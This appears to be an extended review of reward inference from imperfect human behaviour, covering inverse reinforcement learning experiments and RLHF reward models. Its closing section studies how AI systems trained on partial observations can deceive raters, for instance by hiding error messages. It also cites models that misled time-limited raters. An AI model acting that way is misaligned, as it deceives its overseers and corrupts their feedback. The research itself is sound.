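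The main tests used 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Only three states carried a reward, and each reward could take four values, which makes $4^3 = 64$ candidate reward functions. The learner observed 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the exact probability of every candidate.

The learner's score was the log loss, $-\ln P(\theta^* \mid \text{behaviour})$, where $\theta^*$ is the true reward. A learner certain of the right answer scores 0, and one that ignores the behaviour and treats all 64 candidates as equally likely scores $\ln 64 \approx 4.16$.

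### Why some biases make people easier to read

Given enough data, a learner with the correct human model could infer rewards better from a biased person than from a rational one, for at least one strength of almost every bias. The only exception was the distorted view of gains and losses. After 30 steps, optimists were the easiest to learn from, followed by people with $n = 0.1$, who treat all of an action's outcomes as almost equally likely. Many other bias strengths made inference harder, especially the extreme ones.

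A bias reduces ambiguity about the reward when it makes people with different rewards act differently. In one gridworld, a rational person always walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a smaller reward elsewhere is worth 0 or 1. A myopic person goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1, so only the myopic person's route reveals its value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* cites findings that suboptimal or failed demonstrations can also narrow the set of rewards that fit.

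Chan and colleagues give exact figures for a driving task in which a car merges into a lane. The learner was given the number of steps ahead that the driver planned, and had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping to a target speed. A learner that ignored the driver's behaviour would score $\ln 4 = 1.386$. A separate test used a standard algorithm that returns a single estimate of all the reward weights. Cosine similarity measures how closely the direction of that estimate matches the direction of the true weights, with 1 for a perfect match. A return of 1 means that optimising the estimate produced the best possible drive, and 0 means it did no better than going straight ahead at constant speed.

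| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Cosine similarity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver who planned furthest ahead revealed almost nothing about the weight, because all four weights led to the same manoeuvre. The more short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The loss of 0.824 is consistent with only one of the four weights leading to overtaking. Overtaking would then identify the weight, while merging would leave three candidates, so the average loss would be $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 = 0.824$.

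The best estimate of the weights did not produce the best drive, so the size of an error can depend on whether we measure the reward or the resulting behaviour. The algorithm also started its search from the true weights, which makes the similarities of 0.999 and 0.940 less impressive. The similarity of 0.350 is more informative, because the search moved far from the true weights despite starting there.

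Information that makes no difference to a person's own choices can matter to a machine later. Suppose a rational person chooses between an action worth $\theta$, which may be 1 or 2, and one worth less than zero. They always take the first, so their choices do not reveal $\theta$. Now suppose the environment changes, and the only way to get $\theta$ is a gamble that yields $\theta$ 40% of the time and $-1$ otherwise. The gamble is worth $-0.2$ when $\theta$ is 1 and $0.2$ when it is 2, so a machine choosing between the gamble and nothing needs to know $\theta$. Chan and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that a machine can learn everything it needs from Boltzmann-rational behaviour in cases where it would learn nothing from rational behaviour.

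### The cost of treating a biased person as noisy

Chan and colleagues then had the learner assume that every person was Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 10$, whatever their actual bias. Log loss rose steeply in the random environments, by much more than it had varied among correctly modelled biases. The driving task showed the same pattern. In some cases, the learner would have done better to skip the inference and keep its initial beliefs.

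Neither ambiguity nor limited data can produce that last result on average. If the human model and the initial beliefs are correct, watching someone may teach the learner nothing, but it can't raise the expected log loss. An average loss above the starting point is therefore evidence that the human model or the initial beliefs are wrong.

The ticked-box example shows how such a loss arises. Suppose either A or B is better by 1, and the learner starts with equal probabilities for the two but ignores the pull of 1.5 towards B. After 100 choices it assigns a probability close to 1 to B being better, whichever option is actually better. It is right half the time, the same as guessing, but its average log loss is about 12, compared with 0.69 before it saw any choices. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so it makes a wrong human model look worse than a count of wrong answers would.

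A rough model of the bias often removed much of the damage. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did far better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner that got the type slightly wrong also did better, as when it assumed that people discounted heavily but they actually planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, or the reverse.

Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount factors is consistent with this, because the 64 modest candidates leave out the extreme rewards that its proof relies on. The restricted set of candidates also makes the comparison between the errors less fair. The candidates have no rewards outside three states, which allows little potential shaping, so the tests could hardly have shown ambiguity to be the largest error.

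The simulations also overstate the practical benefit of modelling biases, because they gave the learner an exact description of each bias and an exact method of planning. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019), the loss from using an approximate planner was much larger than the gain from learning the bias.

### Wrong beliefs about a person's options

A learner can understand how someone chooses and still be wrong about which options they were choosing from, as with the shopper who noticed only the flashy peanuts. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan tested this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. A simulated person picked the best route from a set of routes across a grid with patches of lava, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 2. A robot then inferred the person's reward function from that single choice while assuming a different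 set of routes. Regret is how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the right set, so it can be negative if the mistake happens to help.

| Class | Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Some of the person's options were missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All of the person's options, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 |
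| B2 | All of the person's options, plus others | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some missing, some added | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the false assumption often made no difference to what the robot did. Errors were nearly harmless on average when the person could choose the best option. The figures for A1 and A2 are opposite because of a symmetry. Suppose a person would choose the same route from set X as from set Y. If assuming Y when the person has X gives a regret of 0.5, then assuming X when the person has Y gives a regret of −0.5. If both situations are equally common, the average regret is exactly zero.

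In class B3, the error can make the robot infer the opposite of what the person wants. In one case, the person had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot believed that the person had turned down shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted to walk a long way through lava.

The average for B3 depends heavily on a few such cases. Each class had only 24 tests, and the worst B3 test, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of B3's total regret. The experiment is good evidence that this error can be disastrous, but it gives only a rough idea of the error's typical size.

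Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. If people have at least two options and the robot's set includes them all, the set contains something worse than their choice, which limits how far the inference can go wrong. The advice would not help the shopper, who had noticed only one pack, which was the worst option in the robot's set.

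An ordinary human assumption can cause the same problem. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since that is what the word "goal" suggests. The robot learned as if the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This mismatch lowered the robot's reward by 0.666, about a third of the reward for reaching the goal.

### People who teach and people who just act

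People may behave differently when they know a machine is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares "literal" people, who just pursue their goal, with "pedagogic" people, who also try to show what the goal is. Suppose a robot needs to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, a literal person walks on the grass half the time and on the pavement half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both stay on the pavement.

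Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden, then sees someone on the pavement. It raises the chance to two thirds if it assumes people are literal, but becomes certain if it assumes they are teaching. If the person is in fact teaching, the robot that assumed literal behaviour is correct but too cautious, and if the person is just walking, the robot that assumed teaching is more certain than the evidence justifies.

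Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Write $U(H,R)$ for how well a person $H$ and a robot $R$ do together, with 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Then

$$U(H_1,R_1) \ge U(H_1,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_1).$$

The outer inequalities hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because a literal robot does at least as well when people teach it as when they don't. Wrongly assuming that people are teaching is therefore at least as bad as wrongly assuming that they are not.

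Milli and Dragan tested this on real people, using data that Ho and colleagues had collected in 2016 from 60 online participants. The participants moved around a grid with one goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for themselves. The others also earned whatever points a learner would score after watching them.

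As predicted, the pedagogic robot, which assumed that people were teaching, did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. Surprisingly, it did no better than the literal robot even when people were trying to teach. The pedagogic model described only 70% of those people better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at the lower accuracy. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that no one had described.

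A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted the teachers' actions much better than a model of either kind alone, but using it did not improve the robot's inferences about the reward. This evidence from real people agrees with Christiano's view that predictive accuracy is the wrong standard for a human model.

Milli and Dragan also give a small numerical example in which the model that predicts actions better is worse at inferring rewards. It makes nine observed actions four times as probable as the other model does, yet it assigns the nine true rewards a joint probability of 0.125, against 0.148 for the other model (after correcting a slip in the printed formula). This result is less general than it looks, because it depends on the learner wrongly assuming that both rewards are equally common, when one is twice as common as the other. The better predictor matches the observed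 frequencies exactly, and with the right proportions it assigns the true rewards the higher joint probability, 0.148 against 0.128. Improving one assumption can therefore make inference worse while another assumption is still false.

### Varying the data and the model together

Two studies from 2026 vary both the amount of data and the size of a modelling error. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated people at four levels of the noise parameter $\beta$, from nearly random to nearly optimal. For each kind of person, they trained learners with $\beta$ set to each of the four values, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations, and repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds. They measured how far the learner's probability of choosing the best action fell below the simulated person's.

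With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed that people were noisier than they were. As the number of demonstrations grew, the value it assumed for the rationality parameter $\beta$ explained more of the variation in the results. Overall, slightly underestimating people's rationality was safer than overestimating it.

In theory, a wrong $\beta$ changes the size of the inferred reward but not how it ranks policies. If someone is ten times as consistent as the learner assumes, the learner needs a reward ten times the true one to explain their behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds the condition that the learner must allow rewards of the size needed. Bajgar and colleagues' learner had a prior on reward size, which would make it less likely to infer such a large reward. This may be why $\beta$ mattered in their test. They measured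 action probabilities, not the ranking of policies, so their result doesn't contradict the theory.

In the other study, a synthetic test, Zolnouri and Cayci gave the learner false beliefs about the world rather than about how people choose. They combined eight dataset sizes, from 10 to 50,000 comparisons, with five levels of belief error, from 0.05 to 0.30, and ran 100 trials for each combination.

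| Experiment | What varied | What stayed fixed | Which error was larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Bias and its strength, assumed model, 3 to 30 steps | 64 candidate rewards, exact inference | Wrong human model |
| Freedman and colleagues | Options the person had and options the robot assumed | One demonstration, assumed noise level | Wrong options, but mainly in class B3; no comparison with data |
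| Milli and Dragan | Whether people taught and whether the robot assumed so | Eight possible rewards | Wrongly assuming teaching; no comparison with data |
| Bajgar and colleagues | True and assumed noise, 1 to 15 demonstrations | Boltzmann formula, range of plausible rewards | Noise level mattered more as data grew |
| Zolnouri and Cayci | Belief error, 10 to 50,000 comparisons | Bradley–Terry choices, five reward weights | Sampling error shrank with data; the effect of false beliefs remained |

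The table supports the view that a wrong human model matters more as data accumulate. It provides little evidence about ambiguity, because none of these experiments varied the range of possible rewards while keeping the person and the data the same. Most also ruled out the more troublesome rewards in advance. A test that let the learner choose freely among rewards related by potential shaping, then moved it to a new environment, could give a different ranking.

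### No one knows a real person's true reward

Nearly all the people in these experiments are simulated, and Chan and colleagues explain why. An experimenter can't assign a bias to a volunteer, who already has a mixture of them, some perhaps undiscovered. The experimenter also can't look up what the volunteer really wants, and interpreting the volunteer's own account requires an assumption about how people report their preferences. If that assumption is false, a method may seem accurate only because it makes the same mistake as the experimenter.

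Simulation avoids this difficulty, but the experimenter then decides how large each error is. For instance, *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a biased teacher by adding a random vector of a chosen size to the true reward weights. It also adds noise to the true preferences, describing the result as a realistic level of disagreement in which the noise could affect about 30% of comparisons. With the settings it gives, the noise would reverse only about 2.5% of the answers. A different choice of noise or bias could change which error looks larger, and the simulation can't show which choice resembles real people. An article on the AI research website AIhub cites a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data generated with the standard human models.

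Games partly avoid this problem because they come with a goal. This let Hong and colleagues use human data alongside their simulations in control tasks such as Lunar Lander. Ho and colleagues went further and paid participants two cents a point, so Milli and Dragan knew the reward that the experiment had given each person.

But even a paid participant may want something besides the payment. Crossing a dangerous tile costs four cents, and someone who finds a long detour tedious may prefer to lose the four cents. The researcher would record a mistake, although the participant did what they wanted. Larger payments would make this less likely, but they might also make people more careful than they are in ordinary life, where a machine would have to learn from them.

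## Whether human error can be learned from data

A learner can't work out how people err from their behaviour alone because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, any reward fits that behaviour under some planner. A wrong human model is therefore a separate problem from a shortage of data, and observing more behaviour won't fix it without further assumptions or information. Researchers have supplemented the behaviour with tasks where they already know the person's goal, an assumption that the person is nearly rational, or a short list of possible mistakes.

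### Calibrating on a known goal

The ticked box shows how a known goal helps. Suppose a researcher pays the person so that A is worth exactly 1 more than B. With B ticked, the person picks A 38% of the time, so the log-odds of picking A are −0.5 and the tick's pull towards B must be 1.5. The person then chooses between two unpaid options, C and D, with D ticked, and picks each half the time. The log-odds are now 0, so the learner adds back the pull and infers that C is worth 1.5 more than D.

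This conclusion holds only if the pull is the same in both tasks. After 1,000 paid choices, the standard error of the estimated pull is about 0.07, and more choices would reduce it. But if the tick pulls by only 0.5 when no money is at stake, C is really worth 0.5 more, and the learner is off by 1 however much data it has from either task. With calibration, more data can improve the estimate of the bias in the paid task, but it can't correct for a change in the bias between tasks.

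Calibrating on several tasks at least shows how much the pull varies. If it averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the learner can estimate that C is worth 1.5 more than D, give or take 0.5. That range is reasonable as long as the choice between C and D resembles the calibration tasks.

### Learning the whole planner

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a person's entire way of planning. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Its output changes smoothly with both its weights and the reward, so the same training method can adjust either. If the reward is known, the method adjusts the weights until the network plans as the person does. In a new task, it can then hold the weights fixed and search for the reward that makes the network act as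 the person did.

The approach assumes that people plan in the same way in similar environments. That assumption alone doesn't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner and reward, so Shah and colleagues tested two versions of the learner, each with a further assumption. The first assumed that the rewards were known in 7,000 tasks, and had to infer them in 1,000 others. The second assumed that people are close to optimal. It got 8,000 tasks without rewards and began with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

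The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. One person was optimal, one was myopic, and two were hyperbolic discounters, only one of whom foresaw future temptations. Of the last two, one overestimated their control over each move and the other underestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version who followed the Boltzmann formula. The score was the reward earned by planning optimally for the inferred goal, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages the published scores over each group of six.

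| Learner | People without noise | Noisy people |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal people | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann-rational people | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts near-optimal and adapts | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes nearly optimal people | 96% | 48% |

Over all twelve people, both learned planners beat both fixed assumptions. But the results for people without noise support Shah and colleagues' conclusion that using an approximate planner hurts performance more than learning the bias helps. Learning these people's biases did no better than assuming they had none, while an exact planner with a slightly wrong assumption scored 9 percentage points higher. With noisy people, the learned planners did far better than the exact one, which didn't account for noise. The comparison leaves out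 the fairest baseline, an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann rationality.

The version without known rewards depends mostly on the assumption that people are near-optimal. When Shah and colleagues removed the near-optimal starting point, its average score fell from 86% to 3%. They were also cautious because the tasks were simple and the people were simulated, and because they consider it a very strong assumption that someone has the same bias in many tasks. People may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of problem.

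### Learning what a person falsely believes

A learner needs less data if it has to learn only one part of the planner. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people plan well but misunderstand how their actions affect the world. Someone who underestimates inertia, for example, will overshoot a target. The learner observes people in tasks with known goals and infers the transition dynamics under which their actions would make sense. It assumes throughout that people follow the maximum causal entropy model.

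Learning a person's beliefs from their actions takes more than one known goal. If a person always tries to reach the same square, their actions fit a belief that every button leads straight there. With several targets, the same beliefs have to explain movements in different directions, which rules out that explanation. Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a simulated person who had confused the buttons, so that "left" actually moved them down. After learning these mistaken beliefs, the method could infer accurate rewards from the person's misguided actions, while a standard learner that assumed correct beliefs could not. Learning the beliefs and the rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

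They also ran a study in which 12 people played Lunar Lander with nine different landing sites. The participants often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity, and the learned model described a slower game than the real one. The researchers then used this model to help the players. For each button press, the system inferred where the player expected the craft to go and fired the engines that would take it there. Players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

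This is good evidence that a learned model of error can help real people, but the study did not test whether the model improves inferences about what they want. It also did not establish what the error was. A slower game would suit someone who misjudges gravity, but also someone who understands the physics and reacts too late. The difference doesn't matter for help with the same game, but it would in a slow task, where a false belief about gravity still does harm and late reactions do not.

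### Tennis players' beliefs and tastes

Professional athletes have strong reasons to pursue a known goal, and their play is recorded. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) analysed how often servers aim to the receiver's left, right or body. If servers and receivers both chose perfectly, every direction would give the server the same chance of winning the game, since a server would otherwise use the better direction more often. For most of the elite players, the chances differed between directions.

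To explain this, Anderson and colleagues inferred the servers' beliefs, assuming they wanted to win. They compared models of servers who look ahead to the end of the game, to the end of the point, or only to the current serve. In most cases, the model that looked ahead to the end of the point fitted best. The beliefs it implied were wrong, but the servers played close to the best they could given those beliefs. Anderson and colleagues therefore blame false beliefs more than poor planning.

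Small errors on each point add up. The researchers estimated that the best serving strategy would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, provided Djokovic did not adapt. Even with a known goal, there was too little data to fit an unrestricted model. Such a model of serving and its results would have required 4,536 parameters for each pair of players, so the researchers used formulas with 44.

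It is also uncertain whether players care only about winning. *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition* (Dupuy, 2026) uses data from the same project to study how much risk servers take. Earlier work treated departures from the best level of risk as inefficiency. Dupuy assumes instead that players make no mistakes but may enjoy winning a long rally more than winning with an unreturned serve. On this assumption, 119 of 151 players prefer to win by rallies, and for 76 of them the preference is statistically significant. Caring only about winning would raise a player's chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and expected prize money at a Grand Slam tournament by about $33,000.

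These studies don't contradict each other, because one is about direction and the other about risk, but each assumes what the other estimates. Anderson and colleagues fix the goal and identify mistakes, while Dupuy assumes that players make no mistakes and infers their preferences. A coaching system based on Anderson and colleagues' approach would tell a cautious server to take more risks, whereas one based on Dupuy's would recommend no change. Dupuy supports his interpretation with evidence from outside the matches, including players' statements about enjoyment and the roughly 90% of training time that top players spend on rallies. This is the right kind of evidence, though players may also practise rallies because they are hard to master.

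### Choosing from a short list of mistakes

A learner can infer goals and mistakes together, even when no goal is known in advance, if it considers only a few kinds of mistake. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allow for false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting and random noise. In their main example, a person walks towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A nearer branch of the same shop was available from the start, so the route was inefficient whether the person's goal was a doughnut or the café.

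Some made-up distances show how much such a detour can reveal. Suppose the nearer branch is 3 steps from the start and the café is 7. After 3 steps towards the café, the walker is 1 step from the other branch and 4 from the café. The walker divides the value of anything $d$ steps away by $1+d$ and doesn't foresee the temptation. If a doughnut is worth 5 and the café is worth $v$, setting out for the café and then giving in requires

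$$\frac{v}{1+7} > \frac{5}{1+3} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{v}{1+4} < \frac{5}{1+1}.$$

The café must therefore be worth between 10 and 12.5. A different discount rate changes these limits, but the lower limit always stays above 5, so the walker prefers the café despite ending up with a doughnut. A learner that doesn't allow for temptation has to treat part of the route as a random mistake.

The inference depends on the right explanation being on the list. The walker may have wanted a doughnut and not known about the nearer branch. Evans and colleagues include this possibility, and their learner divides probability between the candidate explanations. If the person's mistake isn't on the list, the learner can be confident and wrong. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learner that models only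 hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on that inference could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

Evans and colleagues didn't know any real walker's preferences, so they compared their learner with human judges. After seeing someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once, along routes that suggested temptation, the learner gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. Of 50 judges, 54% also thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is too close to an even split to support the learner strongly, although a model that ignored temptation would infer a preference for doughnuts. The researchers want a better standard than human judgement.

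*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds mistakes in the goal and the plan. Its simulated agent thinks only a few steps ahead, occasionally does something it didn't plan, and sometimes pursues a garbled version of its goal. In one test, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words and produces "paer". Human observers conclude that it wants "pear", while a Boltzmann learner favours "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". In the other test, an agent in a maze wastes a key and can no longer reach the red gem. Observers still recognise the red gem as the goal, while the Boltzmann learner shifts towards a yellow gem because the agent can still get it.

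In both tests, the new model's guesses correlated closely with the observers', at 0.87 for the maze and 0.86 for the blocks. However, Alanqary and colleagues designed the agents' mistakes and told the observers which goals were possible. Knowing this short list makes mistakes much easier to recognize. For example, "paer" is an obvious misspelling only to someone who already knows that the agent is trying to spell one of five English words.

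### Whether a learned bias carries over

The fitted values in the study by Alanqary and colleagues hint that a human model can transfer poorly between tasks, though some parts may carry over much better than others. The Boltzmann learner assumed that every action cost 1 in both games, yet the rationality parameter that best matched the observers was 0.125 in the maze and 2 with the blocks, a sixteenfold difference. In the researchers' own model, the fitted chance of an accidental action and typical depth of planning were the same in both games, but the noise in the search for a plan differed by a factor of 25. The researchers tried only a few values of each parameter, and they fitted them to observers' guesses, not to people's own behaviour.

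The other studies test easier kinds of transfer. Shah and colleagues move the same simulated person, with the same bias, to another grid. In Lunar Lander, the landing site changes but the physics doesn't. Reddy and colleagues did find that errors carry over between people when they assisted each new player with a model trained on earlier players. Anderson and colleagues estimate players' beliefs about a particular opponent, and there is no reason to expect those beliefs to explain the players' behavior off the court.

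It is hard to apply what researchers learn about human error on tasks with known goals to tasks with unknown ones, because the two kinds of task differ systematically. Researchers know the goal mainly in games, sports and paid experiments, which have clear rules and quick feedback. In Christiano's examples of designing a city or running a company, people get little practice and may not find out for years whether they chose badly. A bias measured in a game could be much weaker or much stronger in these tasks, and researchers couldn't tell which from people's behaviour.

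It is also possible to separate what people want from how they plan without knowing their goals in advance. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues showing that observing experts who plan over different horizons can identify both their rewards and their discount factors. This approach doesn't need to assume that findings from games apply to ordinary life, but it covers only differences in how far ahead people plan, and it still assumes that they plan well over that horizon.

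### Whether predicting choices better would help

Large records of behaviour make it possible to predict what people will do without a theory of how they err. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 study by Barnes and colleagues that used a 360-million-parameter model to learn travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. As far as they know, it is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. But a driver who always takes the main road may prefer it or may not know about the shortcut, and even a hundred million similar trips would not show which explanation is right.

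Shah and colleagues' results show that a learner can predict people's actions well but infer their goals badly, and vice versa. They tested how well each learner predicted people's actions after the walls had moved. For the optimal person, the best predictor was the network that had learned the planner and the rewards together without a near-optimal start. It predicted 72% of actions, but optimising its inferred rewards earned only 3% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted 26% of actions and earned 98%. Part of the reason is that several actions are often equally good, so a learner can infer the right goal and still predict the wrong route. The other part is probably that a network trained from scratch needs only the combination of planner and rewards to match the behaviour, so its inferred rewards can end up working only with its own planner.

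A language model trained on millions of human choices would have the same freedom, so greater accuracy alone wouldn't make its representation of goals more trustworthy. This doesn't matter for some purposes. *Predicting Tennis Serve directions with Machine Learning* (2026) treats the server's choice only as something to predict, and a receiver can use the prediction without knowing why the server chose that direction.

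Better prediction could help indirectly, by making the additional information easier to get. For example, an accurate predictor could estimate, without a new experiment, what the person would choose if the other option were ticked. That would separate the tick's effect from the person's values, under the same exclusion restriction as before. A model trained on choices with known payoffs could also learn how behaviour depends on the reward across thousands of tasks, which is Shah and colleagues' method on a larger scale.

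Engineers could also train a model on people's judgements of one another's mistakes, a possibility raised by the spelling-bee example. Evans's and Alanqary's small models already approximate such judgements in toy settings, and a larger model might do so for ordinary life. Engineers could check its predictions against new people's judgements, whereas they can't check an inferred reward against anyone's true reward. But observers can miss mistakes, and in Alanqary and colleagues' blocks game only 70% noticed a mistake when there was one.

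## The three errors in reward models trained on human comparisons

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe how developers usually build a reward model from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Developers take a trained language model, add a layer that outputs a single score $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and adjust it to minimise the average of

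$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big),$$

where $y^w$ is the answer the person chose and $y^l$ the one they rejected. This is maximum likelihood with the Bradley–Terry model as the human model.

### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes about raters

The Bradley–Terry model predicts choices only from differences in reward, so it has no term for what the rater overlooked, how carefully they read or who they were.

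Finite-data error comes from having a limited number of comparisons. If each pair of answers appears only once, the reward model has to estimate the scores of those two answers from votes on other pairs.

Some ambiguity remains even if raters follow the formula exactly. Because people compare answers to the same prompt, adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no comparison. This is harmless when a language model only has to pick the best answer to a given prompt. But a developer can't use the scores to compare answers to different prompts. Neither can a system that plans a whole conversation, which needs such comparisons because each reply influences the next prompt.

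Misspecification can enter wherever real raters depart from the formula, and most recent research on reward models concerns particular departures.

### Raters who look harder at some pairs than others

Raters may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that few of them notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a tie. Xing's model of defaults and attention separates them. In symbols, the log-odds of choosing answer $i$ over answer $j$ are

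$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}(R_i - R_j).$$

Here $R$ is the value the rater would assign after weighing everything relevant, $\eta_{ij}$ is the default pull, and $\beta_{ij}$ is the attention the pair receives. If there are no defaults and every pair receives the same attention, the fitted scores are correct up to scale.

Uneven attention can make the learned ranking wrong. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. At one setting, raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. This could happen if B and C were pieces of code that differed in one visible line, while A solved the problem in another way and was harder to compare with either. Most raters choose the better answer in every pair. But if raters see the three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives B a score of 1.11, A 0.98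 and C 0, ranking B above A because B beats C so often.

More votes would not correct this ranking, but following the majority in each comparison would. Without defaults, low attention can bring the log-odds close to zero but can't change their sign, so the majority still favors the better answer. The ranking error is therefore due entirely to misspecification. The sizes of the differences, however, are ambiguous. For example, A might be better than B by 1 and B better than C by 100, with raters paying very little attention to C's faults.

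If defaults are possible too, the ranking also becomes ambiguous. Xing's Proposition 3 states that any values and any levels of attention fit the votes, provided the defaults are

$$\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(R_i - R_j).$$

The reverse ranking, with A worth 0, B worth 1 and C worth 2, fits the example perfectly if attention is 1 everywhere and raters have pulls of 1.4 towards A over B, 2.4 towards A over C and 3 towards B over C. The unknown default pull is a problem here too, with one unknown pull for every pair. A larger reward model trained on the same votes would not solve it.

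Low attention also makes data scarcer, because the information in each vote shrinks with the square of $\beta$. Suppose two answers differ by 1 and there are no defaults. By Xing's bound, to pick the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error, any method needs at least 4 votes if attention is 1, 324 if it is 0.1 and 32,400 if it is 0.01. Getting raters to read more carefully could be far cheaper than buying 32,400 votes, but a developer might see the problem as a shortage of labels.

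Xing therefore recommends being suspicious of near-even splits, especially on safety questions, and using methods that help raters notice more. He also suggests recording response times. To test whether these carry extra information, he analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference between the bars (0.0001 bits), while the response time contained 0.035 bits. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

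This supports the remedy only indirectly. In the bar task, people could see the difference if they looked. A rater who misses a hidden flaw in one of two answers sees them as equally good, and may take as long to choose between them as in a real tie. Response times may then measure the difference the rater perceived, which the votes already reflect. Xing did not test the remedy on ratings of language models.

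### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a careful rater sometimes can't see what matters. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball, because it looked as if the hand was holding the ball. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

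*When Your AIs Deceive You* is especially useful for comparing the errors because it analyzes both misspecification and ambiguity in one framework. In it, the rater sees only a record, such as a log file, values it by what they believe happened, and chooses between records according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

A standard learner assumes that the rater saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, it learns how good each course of events looks to the rater, not how good it is. The paper considers a system that optimises this score when the record depends only on what happened, without random noise. Suppose the resulting policy is not truly the best, and some truly best policy does not get the highest score. The paper proves that, compared with that best policy, the resulting policy makes raters overestimate its results more (deceptive inflation), gives up real value to stop them underestimating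 its results (overjustification), or both.

The learner can avoid this misspecification if it knows the rater's beliefs, but ambiguity may remain. The paper compares, in four simulated cases, a standard learner with one that knows the rater's beliefs. In each case, an AI system has installed one software package and must decide what to do about a second. In the first two cases it can hide error messages, and in the other two it can print a long log that the user would rather not see.

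| What the rater believes if the log doesn't mention the second package | Standard learner | Learner that knows the beliefs | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a hidden failure | Installs it and hides errors | Installs it and hides errors | Something else |
| 90% chance of a hidden failure | Installs it openly | Skips it | Skip it |
| 90% chance that it installed quietly | Skips it | Installs it quietly | Install it quietly |
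| 10% chance that it installed quietly | Prints the long log | Installs it quietly | Install it quietly |

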